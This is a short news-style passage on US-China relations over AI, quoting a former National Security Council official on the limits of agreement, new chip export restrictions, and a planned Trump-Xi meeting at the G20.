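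Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. America is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs also still unsettled, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
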